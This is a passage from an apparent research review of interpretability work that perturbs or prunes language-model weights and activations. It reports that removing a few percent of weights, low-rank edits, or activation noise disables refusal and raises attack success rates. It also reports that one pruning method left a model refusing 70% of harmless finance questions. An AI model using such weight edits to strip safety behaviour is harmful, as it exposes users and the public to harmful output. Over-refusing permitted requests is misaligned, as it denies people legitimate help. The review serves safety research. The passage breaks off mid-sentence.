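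*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that perturbation studies can find the components a benchmark score depends on, but have no external standard for judging whether those components matter to language itself. The standard it proposes is the clinical record of aphasia, the language impairment caused by brain damage.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a damaged model fails on the same pictures as patients with aphasia. The researchers used LLaVA 1.6, which combines an image encoder with a 40-layer language model of 13 billion parameters, and perturbed only the language layers, one at a time. Within a layer, they chose a share of the "units", which are the 5,120 dimensions of the model's internal vector, and added proportional noise to all the layer's weights that correspond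 to those dimensions.

The grid covered 40 layers, ten shares of units from 10% to 100%, ten noise strengths and 50 seeds. This produced 200,000 damaged models, each naming 185 pictures, for about 37 million attempts. The comparison group was 88 people with post-stroke aphasia who had taken the same test. For each type of response, Yang and colleagues correlated how often patients gave it with how often the model did across the 175 scored pictures.

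Because LLaVA chooses among words by meaning and context but has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, the researchers predicted that its errors of meaning would fall on the same pictures as the patients', but that its errors of sound would not. The correlation between patients and model was 0.50 for correct answers and between 0.32 and 0.44 for five types of error. It was 0.11 for sound-alike errors such as "mat" for "cat" and 0.08 for invented words unlike the target, neither significantly different from zero. This contrast between error types is the study's main safeguard against mistaking general damage for a specific effect.

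The match with patients varied with the layer that received the noise:

| Noisy layer (numbered from 0) | Correlation with patients, correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 13 | 0.35 |
| 22 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.49 |
| 39 | 0.42 |

Every layer from 20 to 32 reached at least 0.48, although Yang and colleagues describe the peak at layer 22 as sharp. The error types also peaked at different layers, from 15 for unrelated words to 39 for nonwords.

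Noise in the first six layers left only about 25% of answers correct, and in most of the failures the model gave no usable name. Noise in the last layer left about 80% correct. Early noise passes through every later layer, which probably explains much of the difference.

Yang and colleagues interpret layer 22 as a place where the model processes word meaning, and cite probing studies that find such information in middle and late layers. One of their supplementary analyses suggests that the severity of the damage could explain the result instead. They sorted the damaged models by how evenly the output probabilities were spread over possible words, a rough measure of severity. As severity increased, the types of error appeared in the same order whether the noise was in early, middle or late layers. The choice of layer mainly determined how severe the damage was. Noise in the middle layers may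 match patients best because moderate damage leaves a mixture of right and wrong answers, without which there would be little to correlate. Comparing layers at equal accuracy would test this.

The choice of units within a layer seems to have mattered little. In a precursor study with 278 patients, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) restricted the noise to the units that responded most distinctively during naming. This changed the share of good matches with patients by about one percentage point.

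### How far the layer map can be trusted

The layer study's results varied little across 50 seeds, with the overall correlation for correct answers ranging from 0.488 to 0.508. But when Yang and colleagues ran the same model through a second software pipeline, the contrast between error types disappeared, and only one or two of the eight response types correlated with patients. They attribute the difference to the pipeline. Varying the seed tests only for random variation, so it cannot reveal whether a result depends on the surrounding code.

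They also tested four models with about 7 billion parameters, using one seed each. The best correlations for correct answers were 0.21 to 0.27, with the noise in layer 4 of one model and layer 22 of another. Each is the highest value from a search over up to about 3,000 conditions. If the conditions were independent and the model's errors were unrelated to the patients', the highest of 3,000 correlations would be about 0.27 by chance. Neighboring conditions resemble each other, so the true chance level is lower, but the published significance tests don't correct for the search. The results are weak evidence that the match extends to other models, and no evidence that the same layer is involved in each.

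Yang and colleagues give several reasons for choosing noise over other interventions. They can increase it gradually, to study both mild and severe impairment, and confine it to one layer. They also argue that noise weakens the signal while preserving the statistical structure of the weights, which resembles the weakened connections described by an established theory of aphasia. In their view, pruning confounds damage with a change of architecture, and setting activations to zero tends to cause collapse. Activation patching instead tests whether one component's activation is sufficient to change the output.

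These are better reasons for modeling a stroke than for locating a behavior. Pruning can also be gradual and confined to one layer, and Yang and colleagues leave a direct comparison of methods to future work. Their noise was also large. Its standard deviation was 1.1 to 2.0 times the size of each weight, enough to make the affected weights typically 1.5 to 2.2 times as large and reverse the sign of 18% to 31% of them. At that strength the small-noise formula no longer applies, and the claim that the weights keep their statistical structure is hard to accept.

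### Susceptibilities of attention heads

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a much gentler perturbation. They sample new weights for one attention head from the neighborhood of its trained weights w*, holding the rest of the network fixed. The probability of a sample w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the loss on the training data, nβ sets how strongly the loss counts, and γ sets how tightly the samples stay near w*. Weights that raise the loss a lot are therefore very unlikely. In practice, the sampler takes gradient descent steps and adds a little Gaussian noise to each.

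For each sample, φ = L(w) − L(w*) is the rise in loss. Its average over the samples, written ⟨φ⟩, indicates what Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the head's "slack": how much its weights can vary without raising the loss significantly. The susceptibility measures how this average shifts when the data distribution q moves slightly toward another distribution q′, such as computer code or legal text:

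χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, where the data come from (1 − h)q + hq′

Estimating this does not require sampling again on the new data, because the definition is equivalent to

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L′ is the loss on q′ and the covariance runs over weights sampled for the original data. Replacing L′ with the loss on a single token gives a susceptibility for each combination of head and token. If the samples that raise the overall loss also make a certain closing bracket less probable, the value is negative once the head's average has been subtracted, and Baker and colleagues say that the head "expresses" the bracket. A positive value means that the head suppresses it.

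They tried the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. They took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text and computed the susceptibility of every head to every token. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in these susceptibilities.

The largest pattern was nearly the same in every head and mostly separated the ends of words from their beginnings. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the remaining heads, including six in the second layer that mainly predict common word combinations. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences. If "Prior" was followed by "Art" earlier in a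 text, the circuit raises the probability of "Art" after the next "Prior". The same split between heads appeared in all four separately trained copies of the model. A third pattern picked out three heads known to help match brackets, along with others whose role was less clear.

Earlier research had already identified these groups, partly by ablation, so the experiment tested whether the method could find them again, and it did. But for two heads and two kinds of text, Baker and colleagues found a negligible correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they ablated the head by setting its output to zero. Ablation measures the effect of removing the head entirely, while a susceptibility measures how small changes in the head's weights affect one token relative to the rest, so the two methods can group heads the same way but differ on which tokens each head affects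 most.

The follow-up by Wang and Murfet adds a causal test. The induction circuit formed sooner when the tokens most closely tied to it were given more weight in training, and later or not at all when they were given less. This supports the link between the pattern in the data and the circuit, although the intervention changed the training data and not the heads.

Sampling each head separately is expensive. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to sample the 384 heads in one saved version of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Neither paper examines refusal, but one could do so by using harmful requests followed by refusals as q′ and looking for heads with an unusual response. A large chat model would also need other analysis tools, since Baker and colleagues do not expect principal component analysis alone to reveal interesting structure in larger models. They leave open whether more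 complex analysis would.

### Noise in activations

Refusal has received more attention in studies that add noise to activations. Developers often speed up a model by rounding its activations or replacing its nonlinear functions with simpler ones, which introduces errors much like random noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, simulated such errors in the MLP layers of ten chat models and measured attack success rate and perplexity (how poorly a model predicts ordinary text).

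As the noise increased, all ten models began to comply with harmful requests before their text became incoherent. At the worst noise level for Llama-2-7B-chat, the attack success rate rose from 1.3% to 56.7%, while perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. The two effects were harder to separate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 69.2% and perplexity rose from 8.05 to 14.79. A harmful-content classifier scored the answers, so gibberish did not count as a successful attack. Shahani and colleagues (2025) also found that activation noise weakened safety training, raising harmful output by up to 27%.

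Zhang and colleagues report that errors in the first few layers harmed safety the most, while errors in late layers did very little harm. Noise in the first layer of Llama-2-7B-chat made the activations of harmful prompts less similar to one another and mixed them with those of harmless prompts. This may be why the model stopped recognizing harmful prompts.

Zhang and colleagues added noise to runs of consecutive layers, so their layer result is less precise than a map made by perturbing one layer at a time. The amount of noise changed along with its position, and their formula and text are inconsistent about whether each run starts at the first layer or ends at the last. They also compared layers only by attack success rate. As in the naming study, early layers could look important because errors introduced there pass through the rest of the network. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of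 LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the most sensitive layer moved after training meant to make the model more robust, so it is not necessarily a fixed property of a model.

### Why the two kinds of noise can disagree

Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Noise δ in the activations and noise E in the weights change the output in different ways:

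W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

Activation noise disturbs a layer more when its weights are larger, and fixed-size weight noise disturbs it more when its inputs are larger. If one layer has weights of typical size 4 and inputs of typical size 1, and another has the reverse, the same activation noise would disturb the first layer four times as much as the second, and the same fixed-size weight noise would do the opposite. The disturbance from proportional weight noise grows with both weight and input size, so it would be about equal in the two layers.

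Activation noise usually changes from token to token, so some of it cancels when attention averages over many positions. But a single draw of weight noise stays the same for every token and prompt, and it pushes similar inputs in similar directions. It could therefore shift a whole class of harmful requests together, toward or away from refusal.

Neither kind of noise shows whether safety training changed the layer, since both can disrupt a signal that merely passes through it.

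### The missing experiment on refusal

No published study appears to have added weight noise to a chat model one layer at a time, scored refusal, and checked the results against activation patching. The closest work, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), copies weights between models instead of adding noise. It found refusal concentrated in a band of middle layers and suggests activation patching as a next step. Experiments with activation noise point to early layers instead, but the studies differ in models and prompts as well as in method, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

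A direct test would use one model and one set of prompts. For each layer, researchers would add proportional noise at several low strengths, using many seeds and both signs of every draw. They would record the log-probability of a refusal as well as whether the model refused, because yes-or-no scores can make a gradual change look sudden. As controls, they would measure the loss on ordinary text and record the answers to harmless questions worded like the harmful ones. They would then compare layers at noise strengths that raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, testing attention and MLP weights separately.

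The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Perturbing each layer of a 32-layer model at five noise strengths, with 50 seeds and two signs, would produce 16,000 noisy versions. Scoring each on 400 prompts would take 6.4 million forward passes, compared with 37 million attempts in the naming study. Perturbing attention and MLP weights separately would double the number of passes.

The researchers would next patch activations layer by layer in the undamaged model, between matched harmful and harmless requests, and correlate the resulting ranking of layers with the ranking by noise sensitivity. Correlating the noise map from half the seeds with the map from the other half would show how much agreement to expect at best. A layer that is sensitive to noise but has little effect when patched might help produce refusals without carrying the difference between harmful and harmless requests.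 A layer that has a large effect when patched but is less sensitive to noise would carry that difference in a way that withstands small changes to its weights.

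## Scoring single weights for refusal, and whether the scores repeat

Researchers can perturb a model's 32 layers one at a time, but 7 billion weights are too many to test that way. To locate refusal in individual weights, they use importance scores from pruning. They compute a score for every weight from a small set of refusals, and treat the highest-scoring weights as the place where the model stores the behavior.

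### Two scores borrowed from pruning

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied two of these scores to refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. The SNIP score uses the gradient of the refusal loss L:

SNIP score of w = average over examples of |w · ∂L/∂w|

The product is the slope term for setting w to zero. Wei and colleagues take its absolute value for each example before averaging. If removing a weight would make refusal less likely for half of the requests and more likely, by the same amount, for the other half, its average effect would be zero but its score would still be high. A high SNIP score therefore shows that a weight influences refusals, but not whether it makes them more or less likely.

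The Wanda score needs no gradient:

Wanda score of w = |w| · ‖x‖

Here x lists the weight's input values over all the tokens of the refusals. The score estimates how much removing the weight would change the output of its matrix. It does not depend on whether the model refuses, and the choice of examples affects it only through the size of the inputs.

### Separating refusal from ordinary ability

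Wei and colleagues collected the 7B model's refusals of 420 AdvBench requests, computed the scores on a sample of 128 prompt-response pairs, and tested the altered models on 100 held-out requests. They measured general ability, or utility, as the average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tasks. The intact 7B model scored 0.58.

Removing the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the model from refusing, but its accuracy on six tasks fell to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tasks have two possible answers and three have four. The removal had broken the whole model, and the study's keyword scoring counted gibberish as a successful attack.

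They therefore also scored the weights on ordinary instructions and excluded from the safety set any weight that ranked high there. Removing the weights left in that set, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% and kept accuracy above 0.5. The separation is much cleaner but still imperfect, since a model at exactly 0.5 would have lost about two fifths of its margin over guessing.

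In the low-rank version of the experiment, Wei and colleagues looked for directions instead of single weights. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, called ranks, each of which contributes to the layer's output along one direction. They looked for the ranks that contribute most to the output on refusals, and kept only the part perpendicular to the directions that matter for ordinary answers. Changing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, disabled most refusals. In one case, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the attack success rate reached 71% in normal use and over 90% in two adversarial settings.

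Removing the weights that scored lowest for safety made the 7B model slightly harder to attack, which suggests that low scores are informative as well as high ones. The results were less consistent for the 13B model, where removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made the model easier to attack. In the 7B model, the weights important for safety and those important for utility overlapped less in the MLP layers than in attention, and the same was true of the ranks.

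Wei and colleagues also compared their scores with probing, by training a classifier on the activations of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads. More than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of utility, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers always damaged refusal less than removing the separated weights did. Accurate classifiers are so common that they are of little help in finding the heads that refusal depends on.

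### Protecting the weights during fine-tuning

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, freezing those weights should protect it when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7B model on harmless instruction data while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. Freezing about two thirds of the weights lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 53% to 23% with the smallest of three training sets, but only from 94% to 89% with the largest.

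They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Many changes to low-scoring weights, each harmless by itself, could also combine to disrupt refusal. In either case, the experiment shows that removing a set of weights and protecting it are different tests, because refusal in the current model can depend on those weights and still be disrupted by changes to others.

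A newer result is more favorable to freezing. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, argue that SNIP wrongly assumes that a weight will change in proportion to its size. Their score, ESI, instead uses an estimate of how much weights typically vary, and it replaces the refusal loss with a judge model's safety rating of the answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to classify news articles while allowing only 10% of its weights to change. The attack success rate on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 15.0% to 15.8% when they changed the weights with the lowest ESI scores, and to 25.4% when they changed a random 10%. Accuracy on the news task was about 90% in both cases.

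The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Qi and colleagues froze 90% of the weights, compared with at most 67% in the earlier study, and trained on narrow tasks instead of general instructions. But the version with random selection froze the same number of weights, so which weights were free to change clearly mattered.

Qi and colleagues also compared the scores by adding noise to the 1% of weights that each ranked highest. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1% with ESI, 37.6% with SNIP and 36.8% with Wanda. Adding noise to randomly chosen weights raised it only to 15.6%. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the answer fully carried out the request, so gibberish cannot explain the increases. SNIP and Wanda find some weights that matter for refusal but evidently miss many others.

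### Ten datasets, four methods

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets out three criteria for a genuine "safety region". Reliability requires that changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests. Locality requires that the change leave other abilities intact. Convergent identifiability requires that different sets of harmful requests lead to similar regions, ideally identical ones. Earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but had not checked whether their regions repeated.

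Li and colleagues ran four published methods on ten datasets each. For each method, one dataset came from its original paper, and the other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of harmful questions and answers. The datasets held 128 examples for single weights, 200 for neurons and 2,000 for LoRA weights. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training two small matrices whose product is added to those weights. The neuron method uses a broader definition of a neuron than usual, counting any row or column of certain weight matrices, and selects the neurons that stay important across all the harmful requests in a dataset.

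For each method, the researchers measured the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of components that all ten regions shared divided by the number that appeared in at least one. They then measured it again after removing the components that the same method rated important for ordinary instructions.

| Unit and method | IoU over ten datasets | IoU after removing utility components |
|---|---|---|
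| Single weights, SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and several cutoffs for what counts as a top weight. The range for neurons covers four models, and the range for LoRA weights covers three.

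Wanda's higher overlap does not necessarily make it a better score. A score that ignored the examples and ranked weights by size alone would have an IoU of 1 but contain no information about refusal. Wanda is fairly close to such a score, since the examples affect only the input sizes. The refusals in the datasets also had nearly the same meaning, which should make those inputs similar. Convergence is useful evidence only if the region also meets the other two criteria.

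The lowest value, 0.01, is for LoRA weights in Mistral-7B. LoRA trains new matrices for each dataset, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Two training runs could therefore change the model in similar ways but have their large entries in different places. This possibility makes the Mistral figure hard to interpret, although the results for Llama-3-8B (0.39) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.45) show that it doesn't always happen.

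### The layer result that did not reproduce

The fourth method uses two stages to look for a continuous run of "safety layers". It first compares the activations for pairs of ordinary questions with those for pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. The activations for the two kinds of pair begin to differ in the middle of the network. Li and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested, with much the same results across all ten datasets.

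The second stage is meant to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers. It multiplies the weights in a run of layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The count should be highest when the run ends at the last safety layer, or lowest there if the constant is below 1.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts. The original code for judging refusals was unavailable, so they built one judge from keywords and another from GPT-4, which agreed closely with a human rater. Even the number of refusals by the unmodified Llama-2 did not match the published number. When they tried three sets of questions on Llama-3, the peaks fell at layers 13, 16 and 28, ranging from around the middle of the 32-layer model to near its end.

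The method gave stable results when it read activations but not when it changed weights. The activations reliably show where the model starts to represent harmful and harmless questions differently, but they do not identify a block of layers whose weights control refusal.

### How to read an IoU over ten sets

For the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, SNIP's ten sets have an IoU of 0.29. This measure counts a weight as shared only if it appears in all ten sets, so pairs of sets overlap more on average. For example, suppose ten sets of 100 weights have 80 weights in common, and the other 20 in each set appear in no other set. All ten together have an IoU of 80/280, or 0.29, but any two have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. Other patterns of overlap can also produce 0.29, but for ten sets of equal size it always implies an average pairwise IoU of at least 0.50.

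Chance would produce almost no overlap. Two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights have an expected IoU of

0.01² / (2 × 0.01 − 0.01²) ≈ 0.005

For ten random sets, the figure is

0.01¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10⁻¹⁹

If weights were selected at random from a model with 7 billion, the expected number common to all ten selections would be less than one billionth. Even at SNIP's widest cutoff, the top 9%, the probability that a given weight would appear in all ten is below one in ten billion. The scores therefore agree far more than they would by chance.

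Agreement by chance is not always so low. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much circuits (sets of components that together perform a task) changed when researchers made different but defensible choices of method. In a model with only 156 components, the instability score was 0.27 for the real circuits and 0.42 for random ones of the same size. Much of the agreement therefore came from having few components to choose from.

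A sharp cutoff can also make similar rankings look different. Suppose that the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve, and that the rankings from any two datasets correlate at 0.98. The top-1% sets from ten datasets would then have an IoU of about 0.31, and the top-9% sets about 0.45. Li and colleagues measured 0.29 and 0.42 for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat. The scores may therefore be almost the same for every dataset, with the sets differing mainly in weights close to the cutoff. Some of that similarity comes from the size of each weight, which is part of its score and does not depend on the data.

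The drop after subtraction is more informative because it suggests that the stable part of a "safety region" consists largely of weights the model uses for nearly everything. In the example of ten sets, suppose half of the 80 common weights also matter for ordinary tasks, and none of the others do. Removing those 40 lowers the IoU from 0.29 to 40/240, or 0.17. Li and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.29 to 0.18, when they removed the top 2% of utility weights.

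### No fixed region, or scores too noisy to find it?

Li and colleagues leave open whether a fixed safety region exists. The circuitry for refusal may be spread out and depend on the input, or the region may have no precise boundary. Parts of the network may also compensate for one another. If two groups of weights can each produce a refusal, small differences between datasets may determine which group scores higher. Yu and colleagues found different sufficient sets of neurons, which fits this account.

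Some of the variation depends on the kind of request. When each dataset contained a single category of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more for categories with similar meanings. The correlations between overlap and similarity ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, but they were based on only ten pairs of categories, and some were not statistically significant. The correlations for neurons were weak, at 0.12 to 0.28.

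But different samples of much the same data also gave different regions. Li and colleagues studied neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after removing utility neurons. When they started with the original dataset and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples one by one, the last addition lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, as if the region were converging. When they added the original dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. They concluded that the region depends on the source of the data.

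Samples from the same source also disagreed with one another. The final IoU was 0.19. If the 23.7% is a relative drop, like the other percentages in the paper, the nine samples had an IoU of about 0.25 before the original dataset was added, even though their average meanings were nearly identical. Most of the gap between a perfect 1 and the final 0.19 would then come from resampling, and only a little from changing the source. The selection rule probably contributes to the disagreement, because a neuron must stay important for every request, so one unusual request can exclude it.

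Research on simpler tasks has found both causes in the same models. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the circuits that GPT-2 and Pythia models use for tasks such as matching a verb to its subject. With an improved score, the circuits were at least as stable across random samples of prompts, and often more stable, with no loss of accuracy. But rewording the prompts changed the circuits for a different reason. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits hardly overlapped, and better scoring can't remove that difference if the circuits really are separate.

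Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, add that a component's importance can vary greatly between inputs even when researchers calculate it exactly. So an average over 128 requests may describe few of them well, and small shifts in that average can change which weights pass a cutoff.

The results in *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with these findings, although they look like a counterexample. *NeST* selected the MLP neurons whose activations best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in ten models. The selections from two harmful datasets had an average IoU of 0.90, but this compares only two sets. If the neurons that differ were unique to each set, ten such sets would have an IoU of about 0.65. Changing only the random seed used to train the classifier gave a lower pairwise IoU of 0.77, or about 0.40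 for ten sets under the same assumption. The experiment also measured which neurons' activations distinguish harmful prompts, not which weights refusal depends on.

The evidence suggests that the low overlap comes mainly from noisy scores and partly from real differences between kinds of request. It does not show that removing the noise would reveal a single region. The 3% reported by Wei and colleagues is best understood as the size of one set of weights that refusal depended on in the Llama-2 models, since other data might have produced a different set with a similar effect.

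Comparing the regions' effects, as well as which weights they contain, would help settle the question. If regions from different datasets share few weights but matter equally for refusing every kind of request, refusal is redundant. If each region matters mainly for the kind of request used to find it, the model refuses different requests in different ways. Qi and colleagues came close to this test by calculating ESI with two judge models. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate to 59.1% with one judge and 59.3% with the other, but they did not report how many weights the two sets shared.

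## Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

The scores that Wei, Li and their colleagues tested identify weights that matter for refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the weights a chat model needs to write a harmful answer once refusal no longer stops it. Their method, behavior-targeted attribution and pruning (B-TAP), sets a very small number of weights to zero and tests what the model can still do. They present it as a way to investigate a model, not a finished defense.

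### A score that keeps its sign

Orgad and colleagues took 412 harmful requests from AdvBench and collected harmful answers from a version of each model with its refusals disabled. If L is the negative log-probability of such an answer, then

score of w = average over examples of (w · ∂L/∂w)

This is the SNIP score without the absolute value. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about −w · ∂L/∂w, so removing a weight with a negative score raises the loss and makes the harmful answer less likely, while removing one with a positive score makes it more likely.

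Suppose removing one weight would raise the loss by 0.3 and removing another would lower it by 0.3. The unsigned score ranks the two equally, but removing both would barely change the loss. B-TAP removes only the first. Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights of the opposite sign makes a model more harmful.

Keeping the sign also lets opposite effects on different examples cancel, so the signed score favors weights that have the same effect on many requests. This probably makes the selection less noisy, but it also biases the method toward finding a shared mechanism.

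To protect other abilities, the researchers used the same kind of subtraction as Wei and colleagues. They scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers and exempted the top-ranked weights from pruning. They used the absolute values of these scores because a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers is worth keeping whether its score is positive or negative.

Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers, not sufficient. A harmful answer also requires grammar, factual knowledge and the ability to follow an instruction, which depend on other weights. So copying the pruned weights into a model that could not write such answers might have no effect.

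### Fewer harmful answers and more refusals

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues pruned about 0.0005% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Orgad (2026) said in a talk about the project that this usually meant pruning 100 or fewer of the about 16 million weights in each matrix.

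Intact models refuse most harmful requests, so the researchers needed adversarial conditions to test whether the ability to answer remained. One condition, called the bypass test here, got around refusal while the model was answering. A harder condition also disabled refusal in the weights beforehand. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and specificity.

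On AdvBench requests kept out of the pruning data, pruning cut the harmfulness score by 92% to 96% in the bypass test and by 82% to 95% in the harder test, while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 0.05. These are the best results from a sweep over many pruning strengths, measured on the same requests, so they somewhat overstate the effect. With a single fixed setting and 150 requests from a different collection, HEx-PHI, the effect in the harder test was smaller. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). The pruned weights clearly matter, but two of the three models kept much of their ability to produce harmful answers after losing them.

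Five other kinds of adversarial test gave reductions of 32% to over 99%. The smallest reduction was for the 32B Qwen model after fine-tuning on harmless data. In another test, the pruned Llama did slightly worse than the original at one intermediate strength (0.245 against 0.218).

Unlike a keyword search, StrongREJECT gives gibberish a low score, so gibberish counts as safe here. Some of the pruned models' answers were gibberish. Qwen-14B repeated a single character, and Llama got stuck in a garbled refusal. Orgad reported that the 14B model could no longer write anything at all in response to harmful requests. But both models still answered trivia questions as coherently as before, so the breakdown was at least confined to certain kinds of requests.

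Pruning slightly reduced general ability. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Qwen-14B. Average accuracy on a group of standard language tasks fell by 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen-14B.

Those benchmarks don't measure the largest side effect of pruning, which is over-refusal. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of the harmless questions before pruning and 70.1% afterward. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B version now apologized first in 73% of cases and the 32B version in 46%.

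### Random weights, runners-up and trivia

Three controls test whether the effect depends on which weights were pruned. In the first, the researchers pruned random weights, matching the original set in size and in the number taken from each part of the model. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. This rules out the amount of pruning as the cause, although this control is easy to pass because most individual weights in a large model hardly matter.

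In a second, more demanding control, Orgad and colleagues left the top-ranked weights alone and pruned the same number from just below them in the ranking. Harmfulness fell again, but less than when the top-ranked weights were pruned, and this gap was larger in the harder test and in the Qwen models. In Llama, pruning these lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative, but the weights just below the cutoff also contribute to harmful answers.

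For the third control, Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions. As they pruned more weights, factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers declined together, roughly linearly, in all three models. So B-TAP can't selectively remove just any ability. But harmful answers draw on factual knowledge, which makes these two abilities unusually hard to separate. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities might be cleanly separable, and a narrower one, such as writing recipes or legal letters, would have made a more informative comparison.

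### Transfer between kinds of harm

If the pruned weights contribute to harmful answers in general, weights chosen using examples of one kind of harm should also affect answers involving other kinds. To test this, Orgad and colleagues sorted the pruning examples by category and removed any that also belonged to the category they planned to test. A request for malware that steals personal data, for example, involves both malware and privacy. They checked the split by hand and ran only the combinations with at least 50 examples left.

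Pruning weights chosen using examples from any one harmful category substantially reduced harmful answers in every other category tested. For example, pruning weights chosen using malware examples reduced Llama's ability to produce hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

They also measured the overlap between pairs of pruned sets in each layer, using intersection over union (IoU). In all three models, the sets for two kinds of harm consistently overlapped more with each other than a harm set did with the TriviaQA set, where the overlap was close to zero. This is more encouraging than Li and colleagues' result for refusal, although that result was for agreement among ten sets, not two.

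The transfer is the better evidence of the two because it measures what the model can do, not only which weights rank highly. However, part of what the harmful sets share may be the form of their answers. Many harmful answers are step-by-step guides, while answers to trivia questions are a few words long. The preservation set includes ordinary instructions, so it should protect the weights that any guide requires, but the researchers did not directly compare the harmful sets with a set of harmless guides.

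### Few weights, many layers

A small set of weights can be spread across the model. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers where pruning would have the same effect as pruning across the whole model. They did this once for the weights behind harmful answers and once for a set of refusal weights found with the method of Wei and colleagues.

Pruning five to seven layers, or 11% to 16% of each model, was enough for the full effect on refusal, but pruning only the first or second half of any model was not enough for harmful answers. In Llama, pruning one block of 16 consecutive layers, out of 32, matched the full effect, but the best block of eight layers within it only lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, no block of half the layers had the full effect. Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal behaves like a gate at one point in the network,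 while the weights that support harmful answers are few but spread across its layers.

An analysis of activations locates harmful generation more narrowly. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) applied activation patching to small Llama and Qwen models, using harmful requests and harmless versions that differed by a few words. They measured how far each patch moved the next-token probabilities toward the harmless result. MLP layers late in the network had the largest effect, and most attention layers had almost none. But they measured only the first token of the answer, which in a chat model often begins a refusal. Their results may therefore show where the model turns a decision into words, while pruning tests which weights it needs to write the whole answer.

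### Producing harm and recognizing it

Orgad and colleagues tested whether language models' ability to understand harm is separate from their ability to produce harmful answers. They pruned the weights behind harmful answers, then asked the models to judge whether a request was harmful or to explain why.

At first the pruned models mostly refused. The share of explanation requests that Qwen-14B declined rose from 1% to 99%, and in Llama the share rose from 50% to 100%. The researchers therefore got around refusal here as well, and found much of the underlying ability still present:

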